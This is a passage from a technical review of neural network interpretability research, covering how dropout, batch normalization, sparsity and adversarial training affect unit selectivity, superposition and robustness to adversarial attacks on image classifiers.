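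Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model of how a network divides limited capacity among its features. Let s_r measure how cleanly a single unit isolates the feature of rank r, and let the feature's importance be proportional to 1/r^β, with β above 1. The network gains log(1 + s_r) times that importance, and its total isolation, Σ s_r, can't exceed a fixed multiple of N, the number of units. The best allocation is

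s_r = (r_0/r)^β − 1

for features up to a cut-off rank r_0, and zero for all the others. The cut-off grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of units. As the network grows, its most important features get cleaner units, but an increasing number of minor features have to share.

A Rosetta neuron in a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters responded to JavaScript. Dravid and colleagues used its activation alone to pick JavaScript out of a collection of code in several languages. The selection scored 0.98 out of 1, and a second model learned JavaScript almost as well from the selected code as from correctly labelled examples. Another unit that responded to JavaScript but was not a Rosetta neuron scored only 0.09, partly because it responded to web code more generally.

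Their measures of selectivity are less demanding than this test. For the vision models, they asked GPT-5.4 whether the 20 images that most strongly activated a unit showed a single visual feature, which doesn't reveal what else might activate the unit. They also studied only finished models, so their results don't show how a large model would perform if a regularizer pushed every unit to specialise during training.

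## How dropout and batch normalization change what units represent

Selectivity regularizers are designed to change what units represent. Engineers use dropout to reduce overfitting and batch normalization to speed up training, but both also affect how many units a person can interpret. The effects of dropout seem to depend on which layer it is applied to.

### How dropout works

A network overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training examples that don't hold for new ones. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe a procedure for reducing this:

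1. For each training example, keep each unit with probability p and set the output of the others to zero. Typical values of p are 0.5 for hidden units and 0.8 for inputs.
2. Run the example through this thinned network and calculate how each remaining weight should change.
3. Average these changes over a batch of examples and update the weights, which all the thinned networks share.
4. After training, keep every unit but multiply its outgoing weights by p.

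Scaling down the weights after training keeps each unit's contribution at its training average. Suppose a unit has an output of 1 and an outgoing weight of 0.4, and is kept with probability p = 0.5. During training it contributes 0.4 half the time and nothing otherwise, or 0.2 on average. After training, its weight is reduced to 0.2, so it always contributes 0.2. A network with n units has 2ⁿ possible thinned versions, and the final network roughly averages their predictions.

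*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) links overfitting to co-adaptation, in which a unit is useful only in combination with several specific others. Such combinations can fit the training examples closely but fail on new ones. With dropout, any of a unit's partners may be missing, so the unit has to be useful in many combinations. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, where ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one that needs fifty people to play their parts correctly.

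Dropout often improved accuracy. On photographs of house numbers, using it in the dense layers cut a convolutional network's error from 3.95% to 3.02%, and using it in every layer cut the error to 2.55%. The benefit depended on the amount of data. On handwritten digits, dropout didn't help with 100 or 500 training examples. The benefit grew with more examples, then shrank once there was enough data to make overfitting less of a problem.

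### Does dropout make units easier to interpret?

Srivastava and colleagues thought dropout changed what individual units represent. They trained two small networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce pictures of handwritten digits, one with 50% dropout in the hidden layer and one without, and drew each unit's weights as a picture. The units trained with dropout seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots, while no unit in the other network seemed to detect anything meaningful on its own. The two networks reproduced new digits about equally well. Dropout also made activations sparser, with many more of them near zero.

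This comparison relies on looking at weights. Two later studies of AlexNet instead used Network Dissection, which scores units against labelled concepts, and their findings on dropout seem to disagree. Bau and colleagues removed dropout from the dense layers, while Zhou and colleagues, in their ablation study, added it to the last convolutional layer, switching off a random half of the channels at each step. Both studies also tested batch normalization. All the networks classified places, and the table covers units in the last convolutional layer.

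| Change to AlexNet | Accuracy | Effect on units |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout removed from the dense layers (Bau and colleagues) | 49.2%, compared with 50.0% | More texture detectors, fewer object detectors |
| 50% dropout added to the last convolutional layer (Zhou and colleagues) | 2% lower | Far fewer interpretable units |
| Batch normalization added to the convolutional layers (Bau and colleagues) | 50.5%, compared with 50.0% | Far fewer concept detectors |
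| Batch normalization added to the convolutional layers (Zhou and colleagues) | Similar | Less information about particular classes in each unit |

Zhou and colleagues removed individual units from the last convolutional layer and measured the damage to the class each one affected most. The damage was much smaller in networks with the extra dropout than in those without it, because information about each class had spread across the layer instead of being concentrated in a few units.

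The two dropout results are compatible because the studies changed dropout in different places. The standard AlexNet in both studies already had dropout in its dense layers. Bau and colleagues removed it from those layers but measured units in a convolutional layer that never had dropout, while Zhou and colleagues added dropout to the units they measured. If dropout removes a bed detector half the time, other units must carry the same information. Units in a layer without dropout can specialise because the network doesn't need this redundancy.

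Another result from Zhou and colleagues supports this explanation. When they added dropout to the last convolutional layer, units in the layer just below it became more important to particular classes. The extra object detectors that Bau and colleagues found were also just below layers with dropout. Perhaps dropout makes units less specialised in the layer where it is applied and more specialised in the layer below.

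Neither study moved the same amount of dropout from one layer to another. The network with dropout in three layers instead of two was also less accurate, so it may have had fewer interpretable units partly because it had learned less. Dropout in convolutional layers improved the house-number classifier, so it doesn't always reduce accuracy.

The location of dropout can't be the whole explanation either, because Srivastava and colleagues applied dropout to the units they examined and found them clearer than units in a network without any dropout. That comparison network was trained to reproduce images rather than classify them. A unit whose weights look like a pen stroke can respond to strokes in many different digits, so it might be easy to describe but carry little information about any one class.

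### Batch normalization

Batch normalization puts each unit's values on a standard scale. During training, it subtracts the unit's mean over the current batch of examples, divides by the standard deviation, and then applies a scale γ and a shift β that the network learns:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

AlexNet trained with batch normalization was slightly more accurate than the standard network but had far fewer concept detectors. Random variation is unlikely to explain the difference in detectors, because Bau and colleagues trained the standard network three more times from different starting weights and found similar numbers each time.

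They suspect this happens because putting units on a common scale makes it easier for training to rotate a layer's axes, but they didn't test that explanation. Such a rotation would make units less interpretable without losing information, as in the earlier example. Batch normalization itself adjusts each unit separately, so it doesn't mix them.

If training did rotate the features this way, accuracy would hardly change, because the later layers could adapt. In the longer Network Dissection paper, Zhou and colleagues froze AlexNet's convolutional layers and retrained its dense layers from scratch. Accuracy reached 51.9% with the original units and 51.7% with randomly rotated ones.

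A network with batch normalization can still have many interpretable units. In the same account, ResNet and DenseNet, which both use batch normalization, had more distinct concept detectors in their last convolutional layer than AlexNet, VGG and GoogLeNet. But VGG, whose standard version doesn't use it, had the highest ratio of distinct detectors to units. These networks also differ in depth and width, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of batch normalization.

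### Redundant codes

Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, treat dropout as noise on a communication channel. If only one unit represents a feature, dropping that unit loses the feature. A network can prevent this by spreading information over several units, so that later layers can recover what is missing.

Suppose a layer has to pass on two positive numbers, a and b, and dropout removes each unit with probability 0.2. With one unit for each number, at least one number is lost 36% of the time. Two copies of each, on four units, lower this to 7.8%. But the four units could instead carry

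a,  b,  a + b,  a + 2b

Any two of these values determine both numbers. For example, if only the last two units survive, subtracting one from the other gives b, and subtracting b from a + b gives a. This code fails only if fewer than two units survive, which happens 2.7% of the time. It is more reliable than making copies, but two of its four units are polysemantic.

The benefit increases when there are many layers with dropout. Let C be the amount of information a layer can carry without dropout, D the fraction of units dropped and N the number of layers with dropout. Marshall and Kirchner estimate how much information gets through:

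without redundancy: C(1 − D)ᴺ

with redundancy: C(1 − D)

After ten layers with 20% dropout, about 11% of the original capacity remains if there is no redundancy. With redundancy, 80% remains, but each layer has to repair the damage before the next round of dropout. Marshall and Kirchner trained a very deep network to preserve its input despite dropout, and it learned to avoid the exponential loss of capacity.

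This argument shows why dropout favours redundancy, but redundant units aren't always polysemantic, since copies of a monosemantic unit are redundant too. Srivastava and colleagues had already considered copies and called them a poor solution because copying is inefficient, like repeating a message to protect it from noise.

Whether mixing is better than copying depends on how the next layer reads the units. In the example, the formula for recovering a and b depends on which units are missing, and a single weighted sum can't adapt to that. Suppose the next layer has to use the same weighted sums whichever units are missing, scaled to be right on average. It could estimate a by averaging two copies of a, and b by averaging two copies of b. Or it could estimate both from two units that compute a + b and two that compute a − b. With 20% dropout, the expected squared errors for a and b add up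 to (a² + b²)/8 either way, so mixing has no advantage. Real networks can make more complicated repairs by combining several nonlinear layers, but the coding argument doesn't establish that they learn to.

In their main experiments, Marshall and Kirchner trained a network to reproduce images with different amounts of dropout and measured how the variation in each layer was divided among independent directions. With more dropout, a few directions accounted for more of the variation, which is a sign of redundancy. But rotating a layer leaves this measurement unchanged, so it can't show whether individual units are copies with one meaning or mixtures of several.

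Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Functional Network*, trained small, fully connected image classifiers, 20 for each combination of design and training method, and linked the units whose outputs were most strongly correlated. With 50% dropout, the units formed more tightly connected groups, which they interpret as sets of units that represent similar features. Batch normalization had the opposite effect. The study didn't examine what individual units responded to, so correlated units could be copies of one monosemantic unit or could share only some of their features.

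### How polysemanticity can rise while superposition falls

Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced superposition in small networks with 16 to 128 hidden units, although one might expect it to increase superposition if it makes units more polysemantic. The networks learned three parity tasks, in which they had to determine whether an odd number of four particular input bits were on. The researchers varied dropout from 0 to 90% and used SAEs to estimate each network's effective number of features, a measure based on how evenly activation is spread over features. As dropout increased, this number fell steadily, by up to 50%.

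The proposed explanation is that when each feature redundantly takes up several units, the layer has room for fewer features and drops the less important ones.

For example, suppose a layer without dropout has four units and five features. Three features have a unit each, and the other two share the fourth unit. The layer has superposition, but only one unit is polysemantic. Suppose that with dropout the network keeps only two features, a and b, and its four units represent a, b, a + b and a + 2b. Superposition has disappeared, because the layer has fewer features than dimensions, but two units are now polysemantic.

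Marshall and Kirchner's analysis is consistent with this. They distinguish a redundant polysemantic code, which can recover from dropout, from a superposition code, which represents more features but has no spare capacity to recover lost ones.

Bereska and colleagues didn't measure how many units carried each feature or how many features each unit responded to, so their explanation remains a hypothesis. The larger networks lost fewer features than the narrow ones, as expected if the limit is space. But accuracy also fell as dropout increased. With 90% dropout, a 16-unit layer has on average only 1.6 units working at each training step, so some features may be missing because the network failed to learn the task. The measure can also fall when a network keeps all its features but uses a few much more than the rest.

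### Dropout and robustness

Tolerance of dropout is weak evidence of adversarial robustness. Redundant units protect a network when some of them fail at random, but an attacker changes the input rather than switching off units. If several copies of a unit respond to the same misleading pattern, one change to the input can affect them all.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that dropout makes networks more robust and that batch normalization makes them less so. They base this partly on the groups of correlated units they found, which in other kinds of network are a sign of tolerance to random failures, and partly on earlier research, including two 2017 studies that reported greater robustness with dropout. They didn't attack their own classifiers. In 2021, Benz and colleagues found that batch normalization increased vulnerability to attack, which they attributed to the non-robust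 features that Ilyas and colleagues had described. Batch normalization would then be a method that raises clean accuracy but makes a network easier to attack and harder to interpret.

Marshall and Kirchner found that dropout concentrates a layer's variation in fewer directions. They cite a study in which networks with this property resisted attacks better, but they didn't test whether their own networks with more dropout were also more resistant.

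None of these experiments measured accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged pictures. Dropping 20% of the inputs during training trains the network on pictures with missing pixels, so it might help with that kind of damage. There is less reason to expect it to help with fog or blur, which change neighbouring pixels together.

### Dropout in language models

*Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (2025) describes a recent trend among developers of large language models of leaving dropout out of the main stage of training. In that stage, a model typically sees each piece of text only once. Repeated exposure to the same examples is a major cause of overfitting, so a single pass leaves less overfitting for dropout to prevent. This fits the earlier finding that dropout's benefit shrinks when data is plentiful.

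In the paper's experiments, models trained without dropout predicted text better, scored higher on a grammar test, and answered questions about a passage more accurately after further training on that task. Using dropout only early in training didn't change these conclusions. For this kind of training, dropout therefore reduces capability without improving accuracy.

Sufficiently large models trained without dropout were also easier to edit with MEND, a method for correcting individual facts in a trained model. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* suggests, based on how well the edits worked, that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so correcting one copy leaves the others in place. If this hypothesis is right, the redundancy that protects a model against missing units also makes its knowledge harder to locate and change.

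The move away from dropout limits how much these results explain about large models. If a model was trained without dropout, something else must have caused its polysemantic units. The results on batch normalization don't carry over directly either, because transformers normally use a kind of normalization that treats each example separately.

Language models tolerate the loss of some units after training. In *Polysemantic Dropout*, Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025) switched off more and more of the most active units in a layer until a model's answer changed in meaning. They tested two medical models built on Llama 2, one for eye medicine and one for mental health. They expected the models to tolerate more missing units on questions within their specialty, and used this tolerance to detect questions outside it. The method worked better than simpler versions of the same procedure. Gupta and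 colleagues attribute the tolerance to redundant, polysemantic units, but a model might also keep its answer because it already strongly preferred it.

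## Whether sparse or less superposed representations resist adversarial attack

If interference between overlapping features makes networks vulnerable, reducing superposition should make them harder to attack. Researchers can test this in toy networks, where they control how many features share each dimension. Nobody knows how to adjust superposition throughout a real image classifier, so in most experiments on real classifiers, researchers instead train the network to resist attacks and then check whether superposition falls. A fall would fit the theory without proving it, because adversarial training might change robustness and superposition separately.

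Other researchers have forced a network's activations or weights to be sparse and then attacked the network. Some of these defences looked strong at first but failed against better attacks.

### Adding superposition to toy networks

Gorton and Lewis trained 30 toy networks to pass 100 equally important features through 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. The networks differed in how often each feature was active, from every input down to one input in ten. Rarer features lead to more superposition, which they measured as

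features per dimension = (|w_1|² + |w_2|² + … + |w_100|²) / 20

where w_i is the vector of weights that carries feature i into the hidden layer. Its length is close to 1 if the network represents the feature and close to 0 if it drops the feature, so the sum roughly counts the features represented. A result above 1 means that the network uses superposition.

They then attacked each network by changing its input by 10% of the average input's length, in a direction chosen to increase the reconstruction error. Networks with more features per dimension were generally more vulnerable. Under another attack, calculated directly from the weights, the correlation between features per dimension and vulnerability was about 0.99.

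Under the main attack, however, vulnerability dipped sharply when the networks used antipodal arrangements, where two features share a dimension but point in opposite directions, as in the earlier example with weights of +1 and −1. Gorton and Lewis do not explain the dip. One possible reason is that the ReLU lets only one feature of each pair through at a time, so disturbing the shared dimension mostly affects one output.

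Changing how often features are active also changes the test inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that this should make the sparser networks look less vulnerable, because an attack has fewer active ReLUs to pass through. More seriously, the least vulnerable networks also represent fewer features. A network with 20 dimensions and no superposition can represent only about 20 of the 100 features. Its outputs hardly respond to changes in the rest, which accounts for part of its robustness.

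### Attacks on a task with a known answer

Stevinson and colleagues designed a task in which each input is evidence for one class and the correct class is the one with the most total evidence, so a robust network doesn't have to ignore any input. They could recalculate the correct class after every attack, so they counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer without changing the correct one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any of the attack sizes tested.

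They then kept the number of dimensions fixed and added classes. The table shows the network's accuracy under attack.

| Network | 1 class per dimension | 2 classes per dimension | 3 classes per dimension | 4 classes per dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

Adding classes also makes the task harder, because the second-highest class score is more likely to be close to the highest. But this can't explain most of the fall. A network with five classes in five dimensions scored 92.0%, while one with six classes in two dimensions scored 31.0%. Even a network with ten classes in five dimensions did much better than the one with six in two.

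The attacks also took the form the theory predicts. The cosine similarity between the perturbations found by projected gradient descent and the best perturbations calculated from the overlaps was 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction, compared with about 0 for random perturbations. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to all the others, attacks between the other classes did not change its inputs.

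A layer's vulnerability to attack depends on how its features are arranged as well as how many there are. Suppose a layer represents three classes in two dimensions, with class 1 along (1, 0) and class 2 along (0, 1). An attack that turns class 1 into class 2 moves the layer's state along (−1, 1). If class 3 lies along (1, 1)/√2, its overlap with this movement is 0, so the attack doesn't change the activation along class 3's direction. If class 3 lies along (1, −1)/√2, the overlap is −√2, so the attack strongly lowers that activation.

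This helps explain when attacks transfer between networks. When inputs were uncorrelated, separately trained networks arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks on one network worked on another. When inputs were correlated in pairs, 33% transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a ring, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement, and 98% transferred.

### Reducing overlap in an image classifier

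Stevinson and colleagues also came close to testing the theory on real images. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and inserted a layer of 2, 3, 5 or 10 dimensions just before the class scores. With ten dimensions, each class can have its own. The attack could change each pixel by up to 2/255 of its range.

| Dimensions in the inserted layer | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on common corruptions | Accuracy under attack |
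|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

Stevinson and colleagues point out that corruption robustness follows clean accuracy while adversarial robustness doesn't, so adversarial vulnerability isn't just a general effect of too little capacity. But their results are also evidence against overlap between classes as its main cause. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the average overlap between class directions from about 0.6 to 0.12, yet the network still misclassified 86% of attacked images.

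The attacks did change with the number of dimensions. With two, the overlaps predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than the original and the target, with a correlation of 0.89, but the correlation fell to 0.16 with ten. The attacks apparently exploited another weakness once the overlap was small. That could be superposition in earlier layers, which the inserted layer doesn't control, or the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues described. So far, researchers have shown only in toy models that reducing superposition makes a network harder to attack.

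Attacks can follow the overlaps even without an artificially narrow layer. When Stevinson and colleagues trained the same kind of network without one and increased the weight decay, the number of dimensions needed to account for 95% of the variation in the network's representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. This shows that ordinary training settings can make overlap more important to attacks, but not that they make more attacks succeed.

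### What adversarial training does to superposition

Gorton and Lewis also trained their toy networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these adversarially trained networks had fewer features per dimension than ordinary ones. In one pair they examined closely, features overlapped about twice as much on average in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one. Adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their level of superposition would suggest, which again suggests that robustness depends on how features are arranged as well as how many there are.

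For evidence from a real model, they used ResNet18 classifiers that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of various sizes. They trained SAEs on the activations at four depths, allowing each SAE only 8, 16 or 32 active features per input. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the SAE rebuilt its activations. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as less superposition, because a network with fewer features leaves the SAE with less to miss. (They list layer widths of 256 to 2,048, which are those of the larger ResNet-50, so either the widths or the name of the network must be wrong.)

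They couldn't think of another explanation for the lower error, but adversarial training might make activations vary in fewer directions. Almost any compact description would then fit the activations better, however much the features overlap. One could check this by also rebuilding the activations with principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation without looking for sparse features.

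They also used the SAEs to compare clean and attacked pictures. In the last group of layers, an attack by projected gradient descent raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351. One would expect this if the attack works by slightly activating many overlapping features. The fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack, raised the number only to 128. In earlier layers, the increases ranged from 3% to 39%. However, extra features could also activate because attacked pictures differ from the ones the SAEs learned from. Testing pictures with the same amount of random noise would help separate the two explanations.

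### Counting features by entropy

Bereska and colleagues set out to test whether adversarial training always reduces superposition, and found that it doesn't. Their measure also starts with an SAE. For each SAE feature i, they calculate its share p_i of the total activation of all features over many inputs. They turn these shares into an effective number of features, F, using entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread, and divide by the number of units, N:

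F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

superposition = F / N

If four features have equal shares of the activation, F is 4, and the superposition in a layer of two units is 2. If one feature has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6 and the superposition is 1.3. Rare and weak features therefore count for less. Bereska and colleagues tested the measure on toy networks with known features. Estimates from SAEs had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated from the networks' weights.

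They then applied adversarial training to networks of many sizes, using MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10. On the first two datasets, they also varied the number of classes. The direction of the effect depended on how hard the task was for a network of that size:

- With two classes, the effective number of features rose to as much as double its usual level. With ten, it fell by up to 60%, particularly in early layers.
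- The smallest single-layer networks, with 8 units or filters, lost features on every task. The largest, with 512 units or 64 filters, gained them even with ten classes.
- In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half their features, while the late layers gained up to four times as many. Shrinking the network to a quarter of its width removed the late gains.

Bereska and colleagues suggest that a network with spare capacity can add features that help it resist attacks, while a network without spare capacity has to drop features. Two results don't fit this pattern, and the researchers have no explanation for either. With three classes, mild adversarial training increased the number of features and stronger training reduced it. Some networks trained on two classes also ended up with fewer features than those trained on three.

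### Do the measurements conflict?

| Network and data | Measure | Effect of adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Toy networks, 100 features in 20 dimensions | Features per dimension, from the weights | Falls |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | SAE error with a fixed number of active features | Falls |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Effective number of features, from entropy | Falls in early layers, rises in late ones |
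| Small networks, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST | Effective number of features, from entropy | Falls on hard tasks or in narrow networks, rises on easy tasks or in wide ones |

Differences between the datasets could explain much of the disagreement. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has ten, so a ResNet18 has far less spare capacity when trained on ImageNet. Bereska and colleagues' explanation would imply that the ImageNet network loses features, and that the toy networks do too, since they have five times as many features as dimensions.

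The measures can also move in opposite directions in a single network. Suppose a layer changes from using 20 features, all at once, to using 100 features equally often but one at a time. Its effective number of features rises from 20 to 100. The error of an SAE allowed eight active features falls, because the SAE had to leave out 12 features every time before the change and can describe every input after it.

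More features also don't necessarily mean more superposition. By Bereska and colleagues' definition, superposition begins only when a layer has more effective features than units (F > N). If a layer of 512 units went from 50 effective features to 100, each feature could still have its own dimension. They report the effects of adversarial training as changes relative to the starting number of features, so it's unclear how many of the wide networks had any superposition. The entropy measure also doesn't account for the angles between features, which an attacker exploits.

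The results therefore show that networks don't always become robust by using fewer features, but they may still become robust by reducing harmful overlap. To test this, researchers would need to apply both measures to the same networks and estimate the overlaps.

### Which features adversarial training removes

Elimadi proposes that adversarial training reduces superposition by removing fragile features, based partly on the experiment described earlier with 30 strong and 70 weak features. In another version, where all 100 features were equally strong, adversarially trained networks still dropped more features than ordinary networks did.

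The dropped features also seemed to cause more interference. Elimadi scaled each feature's weights to length 1 and summed its overlaps with the others. A positive total means that other features tend to activate it falsely. The features that the networks kept tended to have totals closer to −1, which is the total for a feature with one exact opposite and no other overlaps.

This is weak evidence that interference led the networks to drop them. Elimadi counts a feature as dropped if its weights have a length below 0.01, so it hardly interferes with anything in the finished network. Scaling those weights up to a length of 1 gives an overlap that the network no longer has. Measuring the overlaps during training, before the network drops any features, would be more informative.

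The experiments also cover a narrow range, with each feature active on 10% to 22% of inputs. When features were active on 2% of inputs or fewer, the networks kept all 100 features under both kinds of training, so adversarial training doesn't always remove features, even in toy networks.

### Defences that switch off activations

Several defences impose activation sparsity on ordinary image classifiers. They are among the closest tests of the superposition theory on real models, but they are indirect, because a network can have few active units and each of those units can still represent several features.

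Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, randomly remove activations from a trained network. For each input, they make a fixed number of random draws from a layer's activations, with larger activations more likely to be drawn. They keep every activation drawn at least once, scale up the ones they keep to preserve the average, and set the rest to zero. For example, an activation that makes up 20% of the layer's total has a 49% chance of being kept after three draws (1 − 0.8³), so the method roughly doubles it when it is kept.

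They tested random pruning on a CIFAR-10 classifier with 89.8% accuracy on clean images. Without pruning, changing each pixel by two of its 256 brightness levels cut accuracy to 56.4%. They reported that pruning made the classifier more robust. Adding it to an adversarially trained network raised accuracy by nearly 8 percentage points against changes of 16 or 32 levels, but made little difference against small ones. Dropout added no robustness, even when left on during testing. They suspect this is because dropout trains the network to give similar outputs whichever units are missing, so the randomness does little to confuse an attacker.

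Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, replaced the ReLU with a rule that keeps the k largest activations in a layer and sets the rest to zero. The version below keeps 10% of activations. The figures are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and accuracy under attack is the lowest result from five attacks.

| Training and activation rule | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
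|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, ReLU | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training, k-winners-take-all | 89.3% | 13.1% |
| Adversarial training, ReLU | 83.5% | 43.6% |
| Adversarial training, k-winners-take-all | 78.9% | 50.7% |

The new rule raised adversarially trained networks' accuracy under attack by 7 points but lowered their accuracy on clean images by nearly 5. Keeping far fewer than 10% of activations reduced both kinds of accuracy.

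Xiao and colleagues used sparsity to make adversarial examples harder to find, and didn't claim that it removed them. Suppose a layer keeps only its largest activation, and two units have activations of 0.500 and 0.499, with outgoing weights of 3 and −2. The layer passes on 0.500 × 3 = 1.5. If a tiny change to the input raises the second activation to 0.501, the layer passes on 0.501 × −2, or about −1.0. With jumps like this throughout the network, the gradient at one input gives little information about the network's output even a short distance away.

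### How attackers got around them

This is gradient masking by design. A gradient measures the slope at a single point. If each step of a rising staircase tilts slightly downwards, the slope of any one step suggests that the stairs go down, but comparing the heights of several steps shows that they go up. An attacker can likewise get past gradient masking by using information from more than one point.

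The method depends on how the defence hides the gradient:

- If the network behaves randomly, as with random pruning, the attacker can run it many times and average the gradients.
- If one part of the network has no useful gradient, the attacker can use a smooth approximation of that part when calculating gradients, while still testing the attack on the real network.
- If the loss is jagged, the attacker can estimate its overall slope from many nearby inputs, or search without gradients by watching how the network's output changes.
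- An attacker can also build adversarial examples on a different network and hope that they transfer.

Xiao and colleagues list stochastic activation pruning among the defences that averaging defeats, citing Athalye and colleagues (2018). They expected their own rule to be safer because they knew of no smooth approximation to it. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) got past 13 recent defences, including this one, by fitting an attack to each. Most of the defences added no robustness. The researchers behind all but one of them acknowledged that the new attacks worked.

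According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the attack on k-winners-take-all used projected gradient descent with 400 steps and estimated the gradient by averaging. Xiao and colleagues' own figures already contained a warning sign. When they transferred attacks from another network, which doesn't require the defended network's gradients, adversarially trained networks scored 73.4% with k-winners-take-all and 71.0% with the ReLU, so the advantage shrank from 7 points to 2.4.

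Gradient masking can also undermine adversarial training. If the attack used in training rarely finds damaging changes, the network learns to resist only weak attacks. Tramèr and colleagues give k-winners-take-all as one example. They found that many networks that combined adversarial training with an extra defence were less robust than networks with adversarial training alone.

These failures don't rule out that sparse activations can help. Tramèr and colleagues say that some versions of the ideas they tested might still improve robustness, but showing this requires testing each defence against attacks designed for it.

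### Units that inhibit each other

Paiton, Frye and colleagues (2020), in *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks*, studied a kind of sparsity that has a different reason to help. In sparse coding, a layer describes a picture as a sum of a few patterns, one for each active unit. The units settle on this description by inhibiting one another, as many neurons in the visual system do. Each unit's input is

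match with the picture − Σ (overlap with another unit's pattern × that unit's activation)

A unit's activation is the amount by which its input, minus interference from the other units, exceeds a threshold. The units' patterns can overlap, but the layer corrects for the overlap each time it processes a picture.

For example, suppose unit A has the pattern (1, 0), unit B has the pattern (0.6, 0.8), and the threshold is 0.1. For the picture (1, 0), A has an activation of 0.9 and B stays off. Adding a component at right angles to A's pattern changes the picture to (1, 0.5). An ordinary unit with A's weights and threshold would still respond at 0.9. In the sparse coding layer, B now represents part of the picture and inhibits A, and both settle at about 0.56.

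Inhibition therefore makes A more selective for its own pattern. It also means that an attacker who wants to raise A's activation in the second picture most efficiently has to move the picture along (1, −0.75), which adds A's pattern and removes some of what activated B. Paiton and colleagues argue that such changes are more likely to be meaningful to people, and they report that networks with inhibition resisted attacks better than networks without it.

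In the example, though, A is more sensitive than an ordinary unit. A small change in the most effective direction alters A's activation by 1.25 times the length of the change, compared with 1 for an ordinary unit. Any protection inhibition gives must therefore come from which changes work, rather than from how large they have to be to affect a single unit.

This suggests a way to reduce interference without reducing the number of features. Paiton and colleagues gave some layers more units than the images had pixels, so the patterns had to overlap. The units became more selective as their number increased. However, the analysis mainly concerns single layers. A sparse coding layer also takes many steps to process each image, which adds computation.

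### Sparse weights and attacks

Removing connections can also reduce an attacker's influence, depending on how the attacker's changes are limited. If an attacker can change every input by up to 0.01, a unit that adds up 100 inputs, each with a weight of 0.1, can shift by 100 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.1. A unit with a single connection of weight 1 can shift by only 0.01. But if the limit is on the overall (Euclidean) length of the change, both units can shift by the same amount, because their weight vectors both have a length of 1.

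In networks with several nonlinear layers, sparsity seems to improve robustness under both kinds of limit. *Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports that sparse networks were consistently more robust than dense ones until they became so sparse that they lost too much capacity. The sparsity came from pruning, which removes connections, and from a penalty on the size of the weights. Both connections and activations became sparse, so the result can't be credited to sparse connections alone.

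In *Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity*, Wang, Liao and colleagues (2020) also found that sparse weights improved robustness in experiments that combined pruning with adversarial training. They then used a small network's weights to give a larger network a sparse weight pattern, which made the larger network more robust. The survey *Recent Advances in Understanding Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that removing too many connections can make a network more vulnerable than the dense original.

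Superposition isn't needed to explain this pattern. Pruning could make a network more robust by removing fragile features, by limiting how much small changes add up, or by reducing overlap between features. The studies measured robustness but not what units responded to, so they can't show whether the pruned networks were more interpretable.

### Sparse defences in 2025 and 2026

Sparse activations have not replaced adversarial training, which Gorton and Lewis described in 2025 as still the dominant defence, alongside methods that certify robustness to changes of a limited size.

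A small 2026 experiment by Stevinson and colleagues suggests that adding sparse features to an already trained model gives little protection. They took a version of CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with text, and replaced its activations in one layer at a time with an SAE's reconstruction. They tested it on pictures that the original model classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it. With an SAE in one of the early or middle layers, the model classified only 1% to 2% of the attacked pictures correctly. With one in a late layer, it classified 11% correctly, but accuracy on clean pictures fell from 100% to 86%. The attack wasn't designed to get past the SAE, and one that was would probably reduce this gain.

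Adding an SAE doesn't change the features the model itself learned. Bereska and colleagues propose designing a network to limit superposition, then measuring how its robustness changes. The design could use softmax linear units, an activation function intended to make units more interpretable. Unlike adversarial training, this approach would change superposition first.

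## Noisy labels, few examples and fine-tuning

The most direct evidence that more interpretable units can help a real image classifier comes from tests with bad or scarce training data, not from attacks. In *Beyond Interpretability*, Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary features with features from two methods that make units more monosemantic. Accuracy was similar when the training labels were correct, but the more monosemantic features did much better when most labels were wrong. But both methods also make activations sparse, and sparsity alone might explain the gains.

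### Two ways to make units more monosemantic

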